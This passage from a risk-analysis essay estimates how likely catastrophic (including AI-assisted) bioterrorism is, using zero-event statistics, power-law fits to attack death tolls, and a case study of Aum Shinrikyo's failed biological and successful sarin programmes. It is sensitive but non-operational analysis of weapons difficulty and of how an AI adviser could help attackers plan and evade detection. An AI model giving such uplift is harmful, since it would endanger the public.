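| Binder: ideological, biological other than toxins | Since 2011 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binder: criminal, all CBRN | Mostly 2014–2023 | 71 | At least 48 | 48 | At least 64 | At least 3,180 |
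| Tin and colleagues: biological terrorism | 1970–2019 | – | At least 33 | 33 | 9 | – |
| *Changing patterns*: chemical terrorism | 1970–2021 | – | – | 353 | 44 | 996 |
| Carus, as Righetti reports it: terrorists and biological weapons | 1900–2000 | 14 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Deliberate epidemic by terrorists with over 10,000 deaths | 1970 to 2024 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

START designed its ideological and criminal databases to be compatible, so an analyst who doesn't care about motive can combine them for the years both cover, after checking the ideological one for the few suspected crimes it contains. The other rows overlap, so adding them would count many attacks twice. To estimate the number of serious attempts, an analyst would need to adjust the column of plots and attacks down for idle talk and up for unreported plots. The ricin figures suggest that the upward adjustment could be larger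 for weapons that attract amateurs.

An average over the whole period would also hide a decline. START's ideological events have become less frequent since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Every attack since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. *Changing patterns* shows chemical incidents falling from 32 in 2016 to three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. Some of the recent drop may be due to late disclosure, because cases can take years to become public. When START updated its database, its researchers searched as far back as January 2000 for events they had missed.

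## Turning a short record into an annual probability

In the half-century or so that the main databases cover, terrorists have not started an epidemic that killed over 10,000 people. Dividing zero events by fifty years gives an annual rate of zero, which would mean that such an epidemic cannot happen. Statisticians have several ways to get a more believable number, such as fitting a curve to the death tolls of the thousands of smaller attacks and using it to estimate the chance of a much larger one.

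### The Poisson model

Most methods start from the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ events a year, the chance of exactly k events in t years is

P(k events) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For zero events the formula shrinks to e^(−λt). So if the true rate is one event a century (λ = 0.01), the chance of a quiet fifty years is e^(−0.5), or 61%. The chance of at least one event in a single year is 1 − e^(−λ). For small rates this is almost the same as λ, and analysts often use the two interchangeably.

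The analyst's problem runs the other way, from the quiet fifty years to the rate.

### Zero events in fifty years

The maximum-likelihood method picks the rate, λ, that makes the observed record most probable. A fifty-year record with no events becomes more probable as λ falls and is certain when λ is zero, so the estimate is zero. That estimate is not useful for an event that is possible but has not happened yet.

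The rule of three instead gives an upper limit, the annual rate at which fifty years without an event would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−50λ) to 0.05 gives λ = 3/50, or 6% a year, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against also treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. If the true rate were 6%, there would be about a 35% chance of more than three events in the next fifty years.

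To get an estimate rather than a limit, the analyst has to choose a prior. The common choices work like an imaginary record added to the real one:

estimated rate = (real events + imaginary events) / (real years + imaginary years)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one year with an event and one year without to the record. For a 50-year record with no events, that gives 1/52, or about 1.9% a year. The rule assumes that every yearly probability between 0 and 100% is equally likely before looking at the record. The Jeffreys prior is designed so that the answer does not depend on the scale the analyst uses, such as the rate or its logarithm. For a Poisson rate, it adds half an event and no years, which gives 0.5/50, or 1% a year.

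| Method | Added to the record | Estimate per year | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Nothing | 0 | – |
| Rule of three | Nothing | – | 6% |
| Jeffreys prior | Half an event | 1% | 3.8% |
| Laplace's rule | One event and two years | 1.9% | 5.7% |

Adding half an imaginary event to 500 real ones would make no difference, but when there are no real events, the imaginary half-event is the entire numerator. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, therefore argue that the standard "noninformative" priors are far from neutral here. When the unknown is a probability, these priors put half their weight on values above 50%. That implies an even chance that terrorists start a major epidemic in more than half of all years, which nobody believes.

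They suggest using what people already know instead. In one of their examples, doctors give a new X-ray contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The old agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives an estimate of 0.02%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%.

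Terrorism has no old agent to compare with, but the same arithmetic applies. An analyst whose other evidence is equivalent to seeing one epidemic in 500 years starts at 0.2% a year. Fifty years without one lower that to 1/550, or 0.18%, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the other evidence. Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year for lone actors without AI assistance also rests mostly on other evidence, and its 90% credible interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. The chance of fifty years without such an event is 99% if the annual probability is at the bottom of that interval and 50% if it is at the top, so the record can do little to narrow it.

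Using the upper limit as a precaution, as some analysts prefer, can lead them to understate a risk. Winkler and his co-authors found this when Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 negative results. When they used the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, an analyst who deliberately overstates the rate of attacks before AI will later understate how much AI has changed it.

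These estimates apply only to the next year. Compounding Laplace's 1.9% over the next fifty years gives a 62% chance of at least one event, but Laplace's own assumptions give about 50%, because each year without an event would lower the estimate.

### Choosing the window

With no events in the record, the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5 divided by the number of years. A record that starts in 1900 gives 0.4% a year, and one that starts after the anthrax letters of 2001 gives 2%. A longer record is better only if the earlier years are comparable to the present. Nobody in 1900 could have built a virus from its genetic sequence, so the early decades are poor evidence about a risk that depends on that ability. But the more relevant period may be too short to use. If an analyst counts only the four years since chatbots became widely available, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 events a year,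 which rules out almost nothing.

White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, uses assassinations of US presidents to illustrate the problem. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecast from the record alone would have been zero for the next forty years. Three were assassinated by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 using the previous forty years would have expected about five more in the twentieth century, but there was one. The rule of three would have helped a little in 1864, because 75 years without an assassination gives an upper limit of 1.6 over the following forty.

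### Waves and copycats

The example of the presidents also shows that the rate can change. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) reports that the number of deadly terrorist attacks worldwide rose twentyfold in seven years, from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. Much of the rise came from Iraq and Afghanistan. A movement that approves of indiscriminate killing can raise the rate for a decade, and its defeat can bring the rate down again.

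Attacks also encourage other attacks. *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process* (2025) cites evidence of contagion in international terrorism in Latin America and western Europe between 1968 and 1974. It also cites similar clustering in attacks by two very different organisations, the FMLN in El Salvador and ETA in Spain. The failed bombings in London on 21 July 2005 appear to have been a hurried copy of the attacks two weeks earlier.

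Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, tested the Poisson model on 250 attacks in Indonesia and East Timor between 1994 and 2000. If the attacks had been independent and the rate constant, about 227 days would have had exactly one attack and almost none would have had three or more. Instead, 130 days had one attack and 12 had three or more, including one day with 36. There were also more days with no attacks than the model predicted.

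An alternative is a self-exciting model, which seismologists use for aftershocks. Each attack raises the probability of another above a background level, and the increase fades with time. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes the simplest version, which has three parameters: the background rate, the size of the increase and the speed at which it fades.

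If an event has never happened, an analyst cannot estimate the last two numbers from the record. They still matter, because a first successful attack might show others that it can be done, which could make a second attack much more likely than the first was.

Waves also weaken the evidence from quiet years. Suppose that one decade in ten, at random, brings a movement that carries out 0.6 attacks a year, and that the other nine bring none. The long-run average is 0.06 attacks a year. If attacks came at that rate steadily, fifty quiet years would have about a 5% chance, by the rule of three. With these waves, the chance is about 59% (0.9⁵), because the fifty years are closer to five independent observations than to fifty.

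### How the size of attacks varies

None of this uses the attacks below the threshold. To use them, the analyst needs to know how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger.

Adult heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. City populations and deaths in wars behave differently. They roughly follow a power law, in which multiplying the size by some factor always divides the frequency by a fixed amount. For attacks above some minimum size,

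share that kill at least x people = (x / minimum)^−(α − 1)

where α, the scaling exponent, sets how steeply the curve falls. With α = 2.4, an attack that is ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare, whether the step is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, show how strange such a world can be. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the same average as now, one of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

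They applied the idea to a database of terrorist attacks since 1968, 9,101 of which killed at least one person. A power law with α = 2.38 fitted the 547 deadliest attacks, which each killed at least 12 people. Power laws also fitted the casualties from different types of weapon, though with different exponents. They concluded that the largest attacks are not exceptions that need a separate explanation.

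Six years later, Clauset and Woodard calculated how likely an attack on the scale of September 11 had been, which the earlier study had not done. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They defined a catastrophic attack as one with at least 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York, and removed September 11 from the data so that it could not influence the fit. The deadliest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

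A simplified version of their calculation fits in a few lines:

- 994 attacks killed at least 10 people.
- With α = 2.4, the share of these that kill at least 2,749 is (2,749 / 10)^−1.4, or about 1 in 2,600.
- The expected number of such attacks is 994 / 2,600, or 0.38.
- The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

The full method uses a technique called a bootstrap to allow for uncertainty in the curve. The computer draws 13,274 attacks at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curve and recalculates the probability. It repeats this 10,000 times. Clauset and Woodard also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than a power law. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard could not distinguish it from the power law in their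 later comparison.

| Curve | Chance of an attack as large as September 11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, minimum size estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, minimum size fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The usual summary is 11–35%, or roughly 0.3% to 1.1% a year. This range covers only the central estimates, whose intervals run from 6% to 67%. The estimate from the Global Terrorism Database was 53%, with an interval of 12–85%. For chemical and biological weapons alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated 2.3% over the forty years, or about 0.06% a year, with an interval whose lower bound is zero.

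They also forecast the chance of another attack the size of September 11 between 2012 and 2021. It was 19–46% if the world continued to see about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4–12% with 400 a year, and 64–94% with 10,000 a year. September 11 is still the deadliest terrorist attack on record, so no attack of that size followed, but even the 46% forecast left a 54% chance of no such attack.

### A curve with few points at the end

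The journal printed six discussions of the paper, including White's. Paddock (2013) notes in *Editorial* that the discussants questioned how best to model extreme events and whether attacks are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

In a 2013 *Discussion*, Reich and Porter fitted a more flexible curve to the same attacks and varied the size at which the tail begins.

| Attacks used | Number of attacks | Chance of an attack as large as September 11 | 90% interval |
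|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 deaths | 853 | 8.9% | 3.1–18.3% |
| More than 50 deaths | 102 | 1% | 0–7.1% |
| More than 100 deaths | 33 | Close to 0 | 0–0.2% |

So the estimate depends heavily on which attacks count as relevant. Reich and Porter compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms bring most of the rain but tropical storms cause most of the extremes. Thunderstorm data would be a questionable guide to tropical storms, and Reich and Porter similarly doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to September 11.

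Mohler (2013), in another *Discussion* from the set, found a similar problem with explosives. Clauset and Woodard had given explosives the highest chance of a catastrophic attack of any weapon type, 37%, but the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings deviated from the fitted line. Fitting a separate line to attacks above 80 deaths lowered the chance to about 4%. Mohler also pointed out that, if the power law is right, the deadliest of 994 attacks has a 1% chance of killing about 37,000 people or more, and asked whether knives or guns could ever kill that many.

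The intervals may also be too narrow. In their *Discussion*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on artificial data with a known true probability. The 90% intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied that raising the minimum size discards data, and that a flexible curve fitted to a few dozen attacks may fit chance variation too closely. A simple curve reduces this risk. Reich and Porter had themselves found the power law's estimates much less sensitive to the choice of minimum, but those estimates could still be wrong if the largest attacks follow a different pattern.

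Their other defence is that researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce a power law. In a toy model by Clauset and colleagues, the potential severity of a plot grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the state hasn't stopped it and the plotters haven't given up falls exponentially, and together these produce a power law. If something like this is true, small attacks do provide evidence about large ones. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this with earthquakes, where the same physical process causes small and large ones and seismologists study the small ones to learn about the large ones.

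The extrapolation to September 11 was fairly short, since its 2,749 deaths were five or six times the toll in Sinjar. Even so, reasonable choices of curve and minimum attack size moved the estimated probability from nearly zero to about a third.

### From 19 attacks to five billion deaths

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie carried a power law much further. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) they used it as one of three ways to estimate the yearly chance that biological weapons cause human extinction. They assumed one bioterrorist attack a year, a curve on which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is x^−0.5, and a 10% chance that an attack with over 5 billion deaths leads to extinction:

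1 × (5 billion)^−0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 a year

That is about 1.4 in a million. They made a similar calculation for biological warfare and got 0.5 in a million.

The exponent of 0.5 corresponds to α = 1.5, a much flatter curve than the one for terrorism generally. An attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing the worst attacks may save the most lives. With α = 2.4, each increase would add less than half as many expected deaths as the one before, and their conclusion would not follow from the curve.

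Clauset and colleagues found the same α, 1.5, for chemical and biological attacks, but they had only 19 attacks and the standard error was 0.2. Moving α from 1.3 to 1.7, one standard error either side, changes the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about 7,500. They also measured the attacks by deaths and injuries combined, and considered the figure for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo, too high. A curve for casualties, most of whom may survive, should not be the basis for an estimate of deaths.

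The assumed rate of attacks has the same weakness. The formula uses the number of attacks per year that kill at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one a year, but of the 42 bioterrorist incidents in their main source, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. On that count, the estimate should be about forty times lower.

The correction also matters at lower thresholds. At a rate of one fatal attack a year, the same curve gives a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills over 10,000 people, which happens to equal the Jeffreys estimate. At one fatal attack in 42 years, the chance is about 0.02%. Both figures lie within Righetti's interval for a lone-actor epidemic, though the definitions differ.

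A more basic objection is that a contagious agent kills by spreading, which the attacker does not control. If a released virus either dies out early or causes an epidemic within Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths, the distribution of death tolls has a gap between those outcomes, which a power law does not allow for. Attacks with sarin or ricin, which are not contagious, cannot show how likely such an epidemic is, and it could be more or less likely than the power law implies.

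Clauset and colleagues found that the power law held separately for guns, knives, fire and explosives, but none of these spreads from victim to victim, so it may not hold for a weapon that does. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their extrapolation "naive" and present all three of their methods as rough guides to the order of magnitude. They consider the result conservative because past data leave out technology that could make biological weapons easier to build. That omission does lower the estimate, but it doesn't make it conservative overall, because the errors in the exponent and the attack rate could be larger, and the error in the attack rate makes the estimate too high.

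Technology could also affect the attack rate and the severity curve differently. If AI led to three times as many attacks of the same kinds, the chance of a very large one would roughly triple, and the old curve would still work with a new attack rate. If AI mainly helped attackers carry out more ambitious plans, the curve would become flatter. Lowering α from 2.4 to 2.2 also roughly triples the expected number of attacks at least as large as September 11, and it multiplies the expected number that kill at least 100,000 people by more than six. The number of attacks that kill at least ten people stays the same, so an analyst who watched only the yearly count would not notice the change.

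## What Aum Shinrikyo's failures show about difficulty

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. It had money, scientists and several years, yet its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone. Its nerve gas killed about twenty people. People often cite this group when they argue about how hard these weapons are to make, and so how much difference AI could make.

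The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. In 2008, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team began interviewing senior cult members, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had asked mainly about the chemical weapons, because those had killed people. The team did not interview Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, and the members it did interview were recalling events from more than a decade earlier.

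### Two weapons programmes

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in the mid-1980s and later predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the group decided in 1990 to bring about the apocalypse, the same year it spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. By then its members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer and his wife and baby son.

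Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes were smaller than its total membership and wealth suggest. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and most of the officials and specialists interviewed for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Staff Statement* (1995) put its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* gives the cult's assets as more than $1 billion. The cult spent roughly $60 million, about 6% of those assets, on all its weapons of mass destruction. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

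The cult seriously pursued two biological agents: anthrax and botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. Its main chemical weapon was sarin, a nerve agent.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Trucks spray what the cult hopes is botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival sect | No known casualties, and the authorities do not notice |
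| Autumn 1990 | Police arrest three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase | The cult expects a raid and dismantles its weapons facilities |
| 1993 | Members release what they hope is anthrax from a cult building and from trucks in Tokyo | No known human casualties |
| 1993 | Members try botulinum toxin again, against individuals and a subway station | No known casualties |
| June 1994 | Sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto | 8 dead |
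| March 1995 | Sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | 13 dead, thousands injured |

The death tolls come from Fox News' *Study*, a report on the launch of Danzig's first edition. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20 deaths for the two sarin attacks together rather than 21. *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports more than 500 people harmed at Matsumoto. Fox News reports more than 6,000 injured in Tokyo, but other counts are lower.

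Even the successful programme worked badly. At Matsumoto the cult wanted to kill the judges hearing a commercial dispute, but the wind shifted, the judges survived, and eight people in a nearby apartment building died. An accident in the summer of 1994 closed the main sarin plant, which was still closed when the cult attacked Tokyo. The plant never reached the planned factory-scale production, though one insider told Danzig's team that a few more years would have been enough.

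### Three readings of the failure

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the cult probably never had a harmful form of either biological agent. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the agent, avoid infecting its own members and spread the agent effectively. Any one of these problems could have made the cult fail, so we cannot tell from the evidence which mattered most.

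Some scholars see the case as proof that tacit knowledge matters. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that Aum and South Africa's state programme ran into the same intangible obstacles as much larger programmes, and that secrecy makes these obstacles worse by limiting whom people can learn from. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), which discusses the book that grew out of this research, explains that a written laboratory protocol is always incomplete. Its users adapt it and rarely record how, so a technique usually reaches a new laboratory when somebody who can demonstrate it goes there. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) credits Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of these programmes, with identifying the role of tacit knowledge in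 weapons work. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) had already concluded from the case that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people claimed.

Danzig and colleagues agree that biological weapons are probably much harder to make than chemical ones, but they put more weight on persistence. The cult kept returning to these weapons after failures that would have discouraged most groups. Danzig compared the danger from groups like Aum to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one is loaded. They concluded that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same."

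The police were slow to act on complaints about the cult, which gave it a great deal of time. The Senate staff's chronology, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, begins with families' complaints in 1989 about kidnappings and assaults. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from the building where the cult was releasing its supposed anthrax. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In April 1994, about two months before the Matsumoto attack, lawyers opposed to the cult reported Asahara's statements about sarin, and the police did not follow up.

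A third reading is that the cult failed mostly through mistakes that a better-run group could avoid. Bleek blames its "often bungling approach" about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. In a comment on Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, a reader with experience handling DNA put it more strongly, calling the cult a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not recur.

The sarin programme helps to separate these readings, because the same cult ran it under the same leader, with the same secrecy and fear of the police. Bad organisation did not stop the cult from killing people with sarin. So either biological weapons are harder than chemical ones, or the cult had suitable chemists but not a suitable biologist. Danzig's comments support both explanations. He said that a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". He also noted that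 Endo was a virologist, although both of the cult's biological agents came from bacteria. A group with an experienced bacteriologist would have been a better test of whether the need for tacit knowledge can stop a rich organisation.

Olvera's essay uses Aum as its main example of the tacit-knowledge barrier, describing a cult with $1 billion and a team that included microbiologists. Olvera says the team's specialists lacked experience with the particular steps involved. This is probably right, but it supports a narrower lesson than "even a billion-dollar group failed". The biological programme had only part of $60 million, and its head had trained in a different branch of biology.

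### Would better advice have helped?

Righetti describes three kinds of help that an AI system might give an attacker. The first is finding viruses that could cause an epidemic, which has little bearing on Aum because the agents it chose were already well known. The second is an "AI Lab Coach", which would teach practical skills and help diagnose failed experiments. The third is an "AI Ops Coach", which would help with planning and avoiding detection. A coach could have addressed some of Aum's problems, but others would have remained even with almost any amount of good advice.

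The cult sprayed its supposed botulinum toxin around Tokyo despite already having signs that it didn't work. The toxin had no effect on mice, and one member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. Poor testing may therefore be harder to correct than it looks. An adviser could have explained what these results meant, but we can only guess whether anyone would have listened.

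The reason they might not have listened is organisational. Senior members exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please Asahara, according to CNAS, and Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's hierarchy left technical decisions to people who were poorly qualified to make them. Advice does little for a group whose members are afraid to pass it upwards. But a lone actor has no leader to impress, so this cause of failure may not apply to the people in Righetti's model. (A lone actor also has no staff, no factory and no $60 million.)

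The cult's haste had a similar cause. Asahara ordered the toxin after the election defeat in 1990, and his followers were spraying early that year. Danzig's rule of thumb is that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. An adviser could have given the cult a realistic schedule, but Asahara chose the timing, and whether he would have waited is also conjecture. Bleek attributes the revival of the biological programme in 1992 to Asahara's whims.

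An AI adviser might have made the most difference to the problems caused by secrecy. Danzig and colleagues found that secrecy cut the leaders off from skills they needed. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that the police would trace its purchases, and in late 1994 it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers. Any specialist it approached might refuse or report the cult. Software that answers the same questions removes part of that risk, unless the developer has trained it to refuse or is monitoring for such questions. It would not have supplied materials, so this too would have been a partial remedy.

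The case for uplift depends most on whether AI can make up for missing practical skill, and specialists disagree about this. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than fifty tries to get one basic technique for moving liquids right. The reader who commented on the essay replied that ordinary coordination and first-year college knowledge are enough for most such work. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI does not overcome the skill barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Olvera expects the barrier to fall eventually, as automated laboratories take over work that now requires manual skill. Researchers have begun to measure uplift in trials, but these cannot directly test whether a chatbot would have changed the outcome of Aum's programme.

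An adviser could also have helped the cult diagnose its failures. When a release harms nobody, the attackers cannot tell from the result which step went wrong, and if several steps are wrong, correcting one produces no visible improvement. This may be why the cult's trial and error worked for sarin but apparently achieved nothing in three rounds of biological attacks.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has four steps, all of which must work, and that a group has a 50% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Perfect advice on one step raises this to 12.5%, so the attack would still usually fail. Moderately good advice on all four, enough to raise each chance to 90%, gives 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The value of advice therefore depends heavily on whether it covers every step, and a single step that advice cannot improve limits the total. If that step stays at 50%, the overall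 chance is 50% even when the other three are certain, and if it has only a 2% chance because it needs years of practice, no advice on the other three can raise the total above 2%.

Better advice might have made biological weapons less attractive to the cult. After repeated failures, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A candid adviser could have told him in 1990 that chemical weapons were a better prospect, and the cult might have put more effort into sarin sooner. This shift would look like a fall in risk in an estimate that covers only biological attacks.

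### How little one case can settle

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about the chance, p, that a well-funded group's biological weapons programme will succeed, and so starts from the uniform prior behind Laplace's rule, which has a mean of 1/2. The probability of seeing a failure is 1 − p, so after one failed programme the analyst's new distribution is proportional to 1 − p. Scaled so that its total is one, it becomes 2(1 − p), and its mean is

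∫₀¹ p × 2(1 − p) dp = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

Laplace's rule gives the same answer, 1/3, because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the one real failure. The 90% credible interval runs from 2.5% to 78%, so the analyst still knows very little. The mean would fall to 10% only after eight failures in a row.

Few people would start from an estimate of 1/2. If an analyst's other evidence is equivalent to one success in ten tries, a single failure lowers the estimate only from 10% to 1/11, or about 9%.

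The result also depends on what counts as a programme. If each of the three rounds of biological attacks counts separately, the uniform prior gives 1/5 instead of 1/3, but the same people made similar mistakes each time, so the rounds are far from independent. If the question is whether a rich group can kill at least ten people with any chemical or biological weapon, Aum had one failed programme and one successful one, and the mean goes back to 1/2. If the threshold is 100 deaths, the sarin programme also counts as a failure.

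A single failure is even less useful for choosing between explanations. Imagine one analyst who thinks the need for tacit knowledge stops nearly everyone, so that a group like Aum would succeed 2% of the time. Another thinks that competent groups would often succeed, but that a group as badly run as Aum would succeed only 10% of the time. Aum's failure had a probability of 98% on the first view and 90% on the second. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so someone who began with the two views at even odds would now give the first a 52% chance. But the two views imply very different forecasts for a well-run group, or for a badly run one with a good adviser.

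People have nevertheless drawn large conclusions from the case in both directions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted after Aum that a mass-casualty WMD attack would occur within five or ten years. Adalja notes that in 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction forecast an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. Neither forecast came true. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the cult became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services, even after the September 11 attacks, which used hijacked aircraft.

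The known cases may also understate the rate of failure, because other groups may have failed without becoming known. Aum's releases in 1990 went unnoticed, and investigators took an interest in the cult's biological work only after the subway attack. If the cult had not used sarin, people outside it might never have learned that it had a biological programme.

### What other programmes add

Bleek counts only one other known attempt to make and spread anthrax by anyone not acting for a government, the letters of 2001. If the suspect, Bruce Ivins, did send them, one trained government scientist killed five people with anthrax, while Aum killed no one with it despite having a factory. We would expect this if the tacit-knowledge reading is right. But Ivins also had good equipment and a harmful strain to start from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to skill.

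State programmes add more cases, most of them better documented. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, finds that state bioweapons programmes were slow and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much the sponsors invested. The evidence includes interviews with people who worked in the Soviet and American programmes. The American programme suffered from divided management, repeated reorganisations and low priority. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led staff to concentrate on following procedure, and sometimes to fake results. Eden and colleagues mention a similar problem in the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, where frightened scientists gave their dictators unrealistic timetables, much as Asahara's lieutenants exaggerated their progress to him.

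The same problems appear in very different settings, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to Aum. Together, these cases support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument more strongly than Aum's case could alone.

These programmes should not be counted as failures, though. A state's programme disappoints when it falls short of its military goals, whereas Aum's biological programme failed to harm anyone. The Soviet programme was inefficient, but it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague, which would be an overwhelming success by a terrorist's standard. The American programme's troubles came partly from a lack of political interest, which is little evidence of how hard the science was.

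The state cases therefore show that enough people, money and time can overcome the barrier, and that bad management increases how much of each is needed. They do not show how a small group with a few skilled members would fare, which is more relevant to AI misuse. The most useful cases would be small programmes with competent staff that stopped for a known reason, but these are the least likely to become public.

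The age of the Aum case also limits what it can show, because the group's biological work ended before laboratories could order many of the materials and services they now buy routinely. To examine whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will hold for CRISPR, a gene-editing method published in 2012, Eden and colleagues ask which tasks still need tacit knowledge. The same question applies to AI, and the answer may differ by task.

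## Estimating how many people would try

Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly returned to biological weapons. The number of other people who would try is one of the least certain inputs to an estimate of the risk of AI misuse, and Righetti expects further research to reduce that uncertainty less than for most other inputs.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as wanting to start a pandemic. Some people would say in a survey that a pandemic might be a good thing. Fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would take real steps towards it unprompted. Righetti's one-month minimum limits the count to the last group and reflects the time that the laboratory work alone would take.

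### Why most terrorists hold back

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to commit it and are busy. Even ordinary murder is rare, at five to eight homicides per 100,000 people a year in the US, and few killers want to kill thousands of strangers.

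Most terrorists don't want that either. They usually have a political aim, such as publicity for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination serves that aim with much less trouble. A contagious disease would also kill a movement's own supporters and the people it claims to defend. This may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

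Terrorists also tend to prefer methods they know will work. Righetti cites *An Army of One* (2013), in which Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson found that lone actors typically choose simpler plots. Even al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for September 11 because of its scale and complexity.

AI could weaken some of these reasons but not others. A capable assistant might make a biological weapon look less difficult, but it would not keep an epidemic from reaching the attackers' families or help a nationalist movement explain the deaths to its own voters. An analyst who expects AI to raise the number of attempts therefore needs to think mainly about people who are held back by the difficulty and have no community or political support to protect.

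### People with no side to protect

Such people exist, though researchers were slow to study them. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) noted how little existential risk researchers had written about who would cause a catastrophe, compared with what technology they might use. *Who shapes global risk* describes two works that Torres published in 2018 as major early attempts to catalogue these people.

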